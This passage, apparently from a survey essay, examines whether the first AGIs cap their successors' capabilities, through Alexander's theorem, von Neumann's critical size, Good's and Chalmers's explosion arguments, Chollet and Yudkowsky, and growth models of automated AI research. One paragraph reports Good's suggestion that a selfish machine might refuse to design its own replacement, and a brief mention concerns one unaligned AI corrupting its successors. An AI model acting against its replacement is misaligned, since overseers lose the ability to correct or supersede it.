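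Published work that develops either suggestion is hard to find. *Self-referential theories* came out a few months after the paper on the Knight-Darwin law, but many of its results go back to Alexander's dissertation, and it is about mathematical theories rather than policy. Interest in groups of AI systems has grown for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new AI paradigms and recursive improvement. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion is already under way in the debates inside reasoning models, in joint work by humans and AI, and in agents that copy themselves and collaborate.

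The pooled limit only partly supports the case for variety. Agents that a single founder created and can vouch for remain below that founder on Alexander's measure, however many there are and however well they debate. They may still achieve a lot by dividing the work or searching faster. Founders from rival companies would have to know different things to raise the limit, so they might add little to each other if they learned from much the same text, even if their designs differ.

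Limiting variety looks like a weak safety measure. The theorem's limit on a lone founder lasts only while the founder's lineage remains isolated, and a system that can't receive data, run experiments or talk to people would be of little use. Several companies are already building advanced AI, so they would have to agree to allow only one founder. Even a perfect limit would apply only to mathematical knowledge.

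Having a single founder would also be risky, because any flaw in it could spread to every later system, and no AGI of separate origin would be available to notice. That would make Ord's worry about one unaligned AI corrupting all its successors more serious. A second founder could check the first and perhaps establish that it is truthful. On Alexander's measure, knowing that the first founder is truthful is one of the things that can raise the pool above both founders. But an independent check seems worth accepting a somewhat higher ceiling on mathematical knowledge. There may be good reasons to want fewer AGI projects, such as avoiding a race between them, but Alexander's theorem adds little to those reasons.

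## The view that each generation can exceed the one before

Alexander's theorem ranks systems by the ordinals they know how to name. It leaves open whether an AGI could build a better designer of AGIs than itself. Design ability keeps a lineage advancing, and people who expect each generation to exceed the one before mostly have it in mind. Their case begins with an idea slightly older than the field of AI, that a maker must exceed a critical size to start a line that keeps improving. Makers below that size produce only lesser things. If this is right, the first AGIs would limit their successors only by falling short of the critical size.

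### A critical size for minds and machines

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing (1950) answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that, on her view, a person could put an idea into a machine, which would respond for a while and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared such a machine to an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor) too small to sustain a chain reaction, where the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

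Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a few were supercritical and could turn a single idea into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" but admitted he had no convincing argument that it could. His distinction between minds concerns how ideas multiply inside one mind, so it doesn't show that a mind can build a better mind.

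In the same paper, Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. The teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil, and the resulting mind might know things its programmer had never known. Turing also warned against assuming that a mind immediately sees all the consequences of a fact it learns. Alexander's theorem makes this assumption as an idealization.

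In lectures he gave in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann found persuasive arguments both for and against the idea that a machine can build something more complicated than itself. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, which suggests that every product is simpler than its maker. But living things descend from much simpler ones, so some makers must have produced something more complicated than themselves.

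He answered that an automaton with fewer than some minimum number of parts can make only simpler automata. Above that minimum, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but had no good estimate. He also said the claim would stay vague until somebody defined complexity properly.

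He did have a design for a machine that escapes the apparent rule that products are simpler than makers. It has three components:

1. A constructor reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller has the copier duplicate a description, has the constructor build the machine using one copy, and attaches the other copy to the finished machine.

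If the description covers only the constructor, copier and controller, the product is a working duplicate that carries its own description. If it also includes an extra part, the product has that part and passes it on. Von Neumann wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve through inherited changes. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, points out that self-replication alone was not his aim, since crystals can do it too. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he saw such evolution as a way to get automata complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems.

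The design shows that a maker need not be more complicated than what it makes, but it doesn't explain where a better description comes from. In nature, random changes supply new descriptions and the environment eliminates most of them. An isolated lineage of AGIs would have to find better descriptions by thinking or by testing variants on its own computers. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later formalized the threshold, proving that it exists and that in most cases an entity's "generation rank" falls strictly from parent to descendant. But its test is whether offspring can reproduce as well as their parent, which is easier than exceeding the parent.

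### Good's argument and a gap in it

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) proposed that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design an even better one, and an explosion will follow. He didn't define "good enough" there, but by 1965 he had defined it as far surpassing every human at every intellectual activity, including machine design.

This leaves a gap. If a machine is better than humans at designing machines, it can design better machines than humans can. It doesn't obviously follow that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by pointing out who designed the first machine:

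1. Humans design a machine, M, that is more intelligent than any human and therefore better at designing machines.
2. M can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design.
3. Humans designed M, so M is one of the machines that humans can design.
4. M can therefore design a machine more intelligent than M.

The same reasoning applies to M's child, with M in the role of the humans. This is a direct argument against the parent limit, and it holds for any founder that is a better designer than the people who built it.

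The second step is the weak one. A better designer might find the same designs sooner instead of finding better ones. A faster player of noughts and crosses still can't do better than draw against a perfect opponent. The argument is also ambiguous about who "humans" are. M may be more intelligent than any single person, but thousands of people with computers, libraries and factories built it, and M might not be a better designer than all of them together. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that each generation can be better than the one before, not by how much.

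### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers addresses the size of the gains in a longer version of the argument. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each of the two later steps.

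Each of Chalmers's premises has an exception for defeaters, his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A war or a decision not to build successors could do this. Good (1962) had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. The first AGIs could therefore choose not to build successors even if they were able to.

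Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, deliberate design should be able to as well. Asking what AGIs can build assumes this premise.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Emulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. Artificial evolution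 and ordinary programming are probably extendible too.

Two equally intelligent first AGIs could have very different prospects for producing more intelligent successors. One built through machine learning might have such a successor within months, while a brain emulation might have no obvious route to one. Chalmers thinks that even an emulation would speed up the search for an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems, because people could run many copies, run them faster or experiment on them. If he's right, starting with a method that can't be extended would delay more intelligent successors but wouldn't limit how intelligent they could become.

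Chalmers also considers the possibility that a lineage gets stuck at a design that no small change would improve. He replies that a design can vary in so many ways that some path to improvement will probably exist. Designers can also spot a promising kind of system some distance away and jump straight to it. He concedes that some kinds may still be unreachable. If the starting point affects which ones are unreachable, the first AGIs could limit how intelligent their successors become, and no argument in this debate, including Chalmers's, rules that out.

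### The proportionality thesis in numbers

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose human designers score 100 on some measure and build a founder that scores 110. The best system they can build therefore scores at least 110. The founder is 10% more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis it can build a system at least 10% better than their best, scoring at least 121. That system is at least 10% more intelligent than the founder, so it can build one that scores at least 133, and so on.

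Chalmers himself gives an example of how this could fail, in which a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table shows how far a lineage gets, as a multiple of the founder's score, when the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the last | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Ceiling |
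|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (gains of 10%, 10%, 10% ...) | 2.59 | 13,781 | None |
| 99% (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% ...) | 2.49 | 460 | About 17,300 |
| 90% (10%, 9%, 8.1% ...) | 1.88 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 50% (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the first child scores 10% higher than the founder and the percentage gain halves with each generation, every child still beats its parent, so the parent limit fails in every generation. But the lineage never passes about 1.21 times the founder's score, however long it continues. A founder that scores 100 leads to at most about 121, and a founder that scores 50 leads to at most about 61. If the first gain is 20% instead, the ceiling is about 1.46 times the founder's score.

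If each generation improves on the last by a smaller amount, the first AGI's intelligence limits how intelligent its successors can become only if the gains shrink regardless of how intelligent the systems already are. The gains might instead shrink because the successors are approaching a level that no system can pass, in which case a less intelligent first AGI would only make them take longer to approach it.

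The table also shows that diminishing returns don't necessarily mean a low ceiling. If each gain is 99% of the last, the lineage's ceiling is about 17,300 times the founder's score. Gains can also shrink forever without producing a ceiling. Suppose they are 10% divided by the generation number, so 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. That lineage eventually passes any level, but it takes about six billion generations to reach ten times the founder's score. In practice, how fast the gains shrink matters more than whether a ceiling exists.

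Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until AI++ is reached. If a hundredfold increase is enough for that, gains of 10% per generation have to continue for only 49 generations. The thesis also has to hold for only one type of system, as long as systems of that type keep producing better ones of the same type.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows what it would mean for one system to be 13,781 times as intelligent as another. Chalmers accepts that rescaling a measure of intelligence can make his argument fail, so he limits the argument to measures that roughly match the ordinary idea of intelligence. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with an ability, such as programming, that improves along with the ability to create systems that have it. If people can build systems that program better than they do, and those systems can build even better programmers, programming ability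 will explode. Other abilities will follow to the extent that they depend on it.

That version explains how Chalmers and Alexander could both be right. In a line of AGIs where each parent can vouch for its child, knowledge of ordinals can't explode in this way, but programming ability might. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that scientific ability would rise with design ability than that happiness would.

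His positive evidence for the thesis is weak. He argues that a 10% gain is likely to lead to breakthroughs and so to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says that Turing differed fairly little from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. But the computers Turing designed weren't more intelligent than he was, so the example doesn't show what a better designer of minds would achieve. It also compares two people at one time, whereas the thesis is about whether gains persist over many generations as the easy improvements run out.

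### The commentators and the superteacher

Chalmers's paper drew 26 published responses. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he wrote that it was "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because each system must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but whether a series with that minimum gain exists then depends entirely on the thesis.

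The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an ordinary computer can never create a machine from a higher mathematical class, one that can compute things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously within a single class. If human minds are computable, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in the class of ordinary computers, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of it. Chalmers added that a machine might get around the restriction by manipulating physical processes in its surroundings.

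The reply also contains a parody that a teacher suggested to Chalmers at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that almost nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may eventually cause diminishing returns.

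The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form can't be what makes an intelligence explosion plausible. The difference must be that AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the pupil's brain. If each generation of AI could only write better lessons for the same kind of network, progress might stall as it does in teaching. A generation that could redesign the network would avoid that particular limit.

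### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked what return a system gets when it invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking, whether through more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. The commentators had not addressed this question. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The return can be large in some circumstances and small in others, whereas a single failure would refute the proportionality thesis.

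Yudkowsky explains the importance of the number with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood uranium well enough to work this out beforehand, but nobody understands the space of possible minds nearly that well. Yudkowsky says he intends the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence.

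In the table above, the share of each gain that carries over to the next plays a similar role to *k*. Yudkowsky describes three cases.

In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Steady improvement takes exponentially growing amounts of computation, so an amount of cognitive work *w* yields a return of only log(*w*). Suppose a system does a million units of work and gets back 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. If it adds those 6 units to the original million, its return rises from 6 to about 6.000003, so improvement has in effect stopped after one generation.

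In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. No single AI contributes more than a small part of progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Later generations exceed earlier ones because of progress across the whole economy, and no single founding AI has much effect on how intelligent its descendants become.

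In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues that brains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve during human evolution, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also notes that humans have used the gains from farming, science and computing for almost everything except making their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains to make the equivalent improvements to itself.

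Yudkowsky acknowledges that this summary of the evolutionary evidence is heavily simplified. The evidence also comes from natural selection, which improved brains without any help from the brains themselves. It therefore suggests that better minds were fairly easy to reach from earlier ones, but not that minds can find such improvements themselves, or that improvements stay as easy to reach well beyond the human level. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and researchers have since tried to measure them for AI research.

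### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Ord cites François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In 2017, Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

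Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He compared trying to make a mind more intelligent by improving only its brain to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

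Yudkowsky replied that the no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, whereas the real world is full of them. Human brains evolved on the savannah and still work on the Moon. A mind needs some experience of its environment, but not necessarily a lot. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days of playing against itself and surpassed what people had learned about the game.

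Yudkowsky has the stronger argument if Chollet is claiming that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Humans depend on their situation as much as chimpanzees do, yet are vastly more capable. But Go is an unusually favourable example, because a program can work out who won without information from the outside world. Chollet's objection therefore shows only that a series of AIs isolated from the world can't learn biology by experiment, which is true whichever AGI comes first.

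Chollet also pointed out that no human has ever designed a mind greater than their own. He thought civilization as a whole would eventually do it, through billions of people and their accumulated tools. But he did not think the resulting AIs could then build something greater than themselves, writing, "No, no more than any of us can."

Yudkowsky objected that this assumes no single system can get much further than civilization has on a problem civilization has worked hard on. Chess and Go programs had already refuted that. He also mentioned a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, which suggests human brains don't combine very efficiently. Natural selection also didn't adapt humans to building AI, whereas an AGI could be larger, faster and specialized for the job.

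These examples show that one system can outdo civilization at a task, but not that it can do so at AI design, because none of those programs designed its own successor. Chollet's objection therefore survives in a weaker form. It identifies an ambiguity in Good's argument, since a founder more intelligent than any one person may still be a worse designer than the research community that built it. Such a founder could have better descendants only with human help. This makes the critical size larger but doesn't show that there isn't one. Many copies of a founder working together might reach it even if one copy couldn't.

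Chollet's third objection was that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Science produces tools that improve science, yet he judged that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine had been roughly linear for decades. He thought other parts of a system become bottlenecks whenever one part improves itself. Larger fields need more coordination, and new researchers need ever more training before they can contribute.

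Yudkowsky answered that the world economy is also a self-improving system and has grown exponentially. Feedback loops also differ hugely in speed, and the fact that many are slow doesn't make a fast one, such as a nuclear weapon, harmless. To estimate the effect of bottlenecks, he guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but couldn't do new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up by a factor of 50, which would still compress decades of research into less than a year. If their computers were a thousand times faster but their brains were no faster, he guessed a factor of 5 at most. He and Chollet therefore agree that bottlenecks would absorb most of a speed-up but disagree about how much would be left.

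Yudkowsky said he broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blamed human bureaucracies and the need for every new person to learn everything from the beginning, and he expected neither problem to affect a single unified AI, though he didn't argue for this diagnosis at length. The record of science is Chollet's strongest objection, because science is an actual self-improving process and Yudkowsky accepts much of the evidence. It still isn't decisive, since scientists have never been able to improve their own brains. If science has slowed because of scientists' limitations, better AGIs could speed it up again, and a founder's own limitations might matter a great deal. If it has slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, better researchers will face the same difficulty, whichever AGI they descend from.

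## The view that the limits lie in the world and not in the first AGIs

Every lineage of AGIs faces the same laws of physics, and a discovery that is hard for one is probably hard for the others. Many people who model AI progress therefore expect its limits to come from the difficulty of research and from shortages of chips and data. On this view, a lineage with a worse first AGI reaches the same level as the others, but later. Growth models from economics make the idea precise by separating a lineage's starting level from the conditions that determine its growth.

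### A growth equation for AI research

Several recent models of AI progress lead to a simple equation, which Ord examines in detail:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines the shape of the growth. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. If r is below 1, it keeps growing, but the percentage falls. If r is above 1, the percentage rises so quickly that A reaches infinity at a finite date, and the model diverges. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He treats divergence as a sign that some factor missing from the model must start to control growth before that date.

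The equation follows from a few assumptions about research:

1. More researchers make faster progress, but they also duplicate each other's work. Progress therefore depends on research labour L raised to a power λ (lambda) that is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.
2. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β (beta) measures how quickly. Together, the two effects give dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of a researcher. The economist Charles Jones introduced this model in 1995.
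3. Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that each does it as well as a human. Let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. With C units of computing power, the AI labour force is L = C × A.
4. Replacing L with C × A gives dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β). This is the simple equation again, with k = δ × C^λ and r = 1 + λ − β.

r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, which makes r 0.8. Each time the AIs become twice as efficient, the doubled workforce raises the percentage growth rate by about 52%, but new ideas also become harder to find, which cuts it by about 43%, for a net fall of about 13%. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by about 15% with every doubling.

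Because A stands for efficiency in this derivation, the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as a rough lower bound on what could happen, since the AIs could also work on making AI more intelligent.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two founders start at A = 1 and A = 2, and k is 1 for both.

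If r is 0.8, A^0.2 rises by exactly 0.2 per unit of time. Over 10 time units, A^0.2 goes from 1 to 3 in the weaker founder's lineage, so A reaches 3^5, or 243. In the stronger founder's lineage, A^0.2 goes from about 1.149 to 3.149, so A reaches about 310. The stronger lineage's lead therefore shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.27 after 10 time units, and to about 1.04 after 100.

If r is 1.2, the lead grows instead. The weaker founder's lineage diverges to infinity after 5 time units, and the stronger founder's after about 4.35. After 4 time units, the weaker lineage is at 3,125 and the stronger at about 572,000, so the initial twofold lead has grown to 183-fold.

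Measured in time, though, the lead never changes. The weaker founder's lineage takes about 0.74 time units to go from level 1 to level 2 when r is 0.8, and about 0.65 when r is 1.2. From then on, it reaches each level exactly that much later than the other lineage, because the equation gives any two systems at the same level the same rate of progress, whatever their ancestors were like.

Multiplying the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − A/1,000) adds a ceiling of 1,000, so growth falls to zero as A approaches 1,000.

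| Exponent and ceiling | Time elapsed | Founder that starts at 1 | Founder that starts at 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8, no ceiling | 10 | 243 | 310 | 1.27 |
| r = 0.8, ceiling of 1,000 | 30 | 983 | 986 | 1.003 |
| r = 1.2, no ceiling | 4 | 3,125 | 572,000 | 183 |
| r = 1.2, ceiling of 1,000 | 5 | 990 | 999 | 1.01 |

With a ceiling, both lineages end at the same level whether r is above or below 1. In this model founders affect only timing.

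A founder could also affect more than the starting level. Its design might be hard to improve, which would lower k or r for its descendants. They would still approach the same ceiling, though perhaps very late. To change how high its lineage can go, a founder would have to change the ceiling or leave its descendants at a level where progress stops. The equation can't rule out either possibility, because its ceiling is an assumption.

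### Whether r is above or below 1

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect r to be below 1, and the philosopher David Thorstad relies on them in his case against an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that people can find each idea only once, and that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains. For example, they have removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

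The usual reply is that harder ideas needn't slow progress if the research workforce grows fast enough. AI researchers, unlike human ones, might double in number whenever they make a discovery. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could offset diminishing returns. Advances in one field of research help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the paper's model diverges within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation assumes that software research can be fully automated, so it doesn't address doubts about whether AIs will manage the hardest parts.

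Tadepalli's more basic objection is that, in the standard equation, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If numbers can make up for ability, a mediocre founder running on enough chips can do whatever a brilliant one could.

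Tadepalli's own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do at all. Efficiency is how much research they produce on those tasks per unit of computing power. Each has a rate of return, which is the number of times it doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, self-sustaining acceleration requires both returns to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AIs can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

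Tadepalli uses data on recent AI progress to estimate capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). These returns are ratios, unlike the exponent r, but 1 is the dividing line for both. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the exponent in the simple equation is 1.2, while the ratio of λ to β is 1.33. Across many runs with inputs drawn from the plausible range, the model produced an explosion 49% of the time.

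That figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten. The capability estimate also relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AIs can complete, and on an assumption about how the difficulty of research tasks is distributed. So the evidence doesn't show whether the returns are above or below 1.

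Neither of Tadepalli's conditions depends on how capable the first system is. This supports the view that the first systems affect only timing, but it follows from the assumption that rates of return are the same at every level of capability. If the first system's design left some research tasks permanently beyond its successors, their capability returns would eventually fall to zero. Humans would have to keep doing those tasks, and the pace of human work would limit the successors' progress.

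### Can research labour replace computing power?

AIs that do research need computing power both to run and to conduct experiments. If careful thought can replace experiments, a growing number of these AIs could speed up progress using existing chips. Otherwise, they will soon have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, and both start at 1. If labour grew a millionfold while computing power stayed the same, research effort would not quite double with an elasticity of 0.5, but would grow about 250,000-fold with an elasticity of 2.

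Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion from software alone is implausible if the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below 1. Ideas would have to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers could set off the explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible if the growth in labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research.

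They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If labs responded by using far more of it per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

But experiments on a large model need more computing power than experiments on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and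 Qu (2026) regard this split as the central empirical dispute about whether such an explosion is feasible.

The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their only figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing came from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company throughout the decade. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

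*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other shortages that could matter: human labour for the tasks that AI agents can't do, computing power to run the agents, and computing power to train new models. Tadepalli's model leaves out training and experiments, so its 49% doesn't account for a shortage of either.

In the longer run, AIs could also help design better chips and build more of them. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research group Forethought, puts the chance that improving software could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improving chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but they suggest that a shortage of chips is more likely to delay a lineage than to stop it.

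A shortage of computing power would slow every lineage, but not necessarily by the same amount, because a good researcher can learn from a small experiment what a worse one would need a large experiment to discover. Whitfill and Wu represent this skill with a number, which has no effect on whether an explosion occurs if it stays fixed. But a lineage that kept improving at this skill could partly escape the shortage. Its founder's research skills might therefore still matter if they affect how fast its descendants improve at learning from small experiments.

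### Why the length of a generation matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain immediately sped up the next. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute to the one after it. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

If r is 1.2, k is 1, the founder starts at 1 and each generation takes one unit of time, then a system at level A produces a successor at level A + A^1.2. The lineage goes 1, 2, 4.3, 10, 26, 76. After 5 time units it has reached 76, whereas the continuous version of the model is infinite. The lineage of the founder that starts at 2 is exactly one generation ahead, at about 256.

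If each generation takes a fixed time, capability in the model never becomes infinite, whatever the growth rate, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential.

Divergence requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose the speed of computers doubles in two years, and AIs running on those computers then double it again. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation times were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total would grow without limit and the model wouldn't diverge.

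Ord proves that a lineage diverges exactly when its generation times add up to a finite total and its gains add up to an infinite one. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their total is infinite.

He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

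Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would start at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AIs shorten each generation. Once generations can't get much shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally level off at some ceiling. A minimum generation time would limit how quickly a lineage improves, but not how intelligent it can become. It would also come mostly from the time needed for factories, training runs and experiments, which constrain all lineages.

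This analysis also makes measurements such as Tadepalli's harder to interpret. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns at higher levels could make up for them or cancel them out. Tiny differences near the dividing line lead to completely different outcomes, and an estimate of 1.07 with a wide margin of error is very near that line.

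### A model with a fixed frontier

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines a delay between generations with a limit on how far research can go. Its model centres on a reproduction number, which, like the neutron count in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, determines whether the effect of a small advance grows or fades from one development cycle to the next.

Suppose a small advance could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing, training and deployment to help build the next system. The advance also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes further research 2% less productive. The reproduction number is the surviving 1.5% gain divided by the 2% loss, or 0.75, so the effect of the advance fades. If the whole gain survived, the number would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

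The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. More staff, money or computing power can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't show that AI progress is feeding on itself. The delay also limits how quickly an advantage can grow. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, for example, the advantage can at most double every six months, however much research happens in between.

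Burtsev then sets a frontier that capability can approach but not pass. Research gets harder without limit near the frontier, so the reproduction number always falls below 1 eventually. He places AGI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way, and chooses a pace that puts AGI in 2050 if AI doesn't help with research. The table shows how the timing changes as AI's potential boost to later research increases. A boost of 3 corresponds to the 3% in the example above.

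| Potential boost to later research | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a boost of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of the boost survives each cycle, and falls back to about 0.75 by the time the lineage reaches AGI. Even that brief period above 1 leaves the lineage permanently ahead of schedule. With a boost of 15, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months, but all five lineages approach the same frontier.

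These results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has measured the boost, the share that survives or the rate at which research gets harder. The shared frontier is also an assumption. Burtsev says a new architecture or theory could move it, so his result applies only within one research paradigm (a general approach such as today's neural networks). If one founder's descendants discovered a better paradigm and another's never did, the two lineages would have different frontiers.

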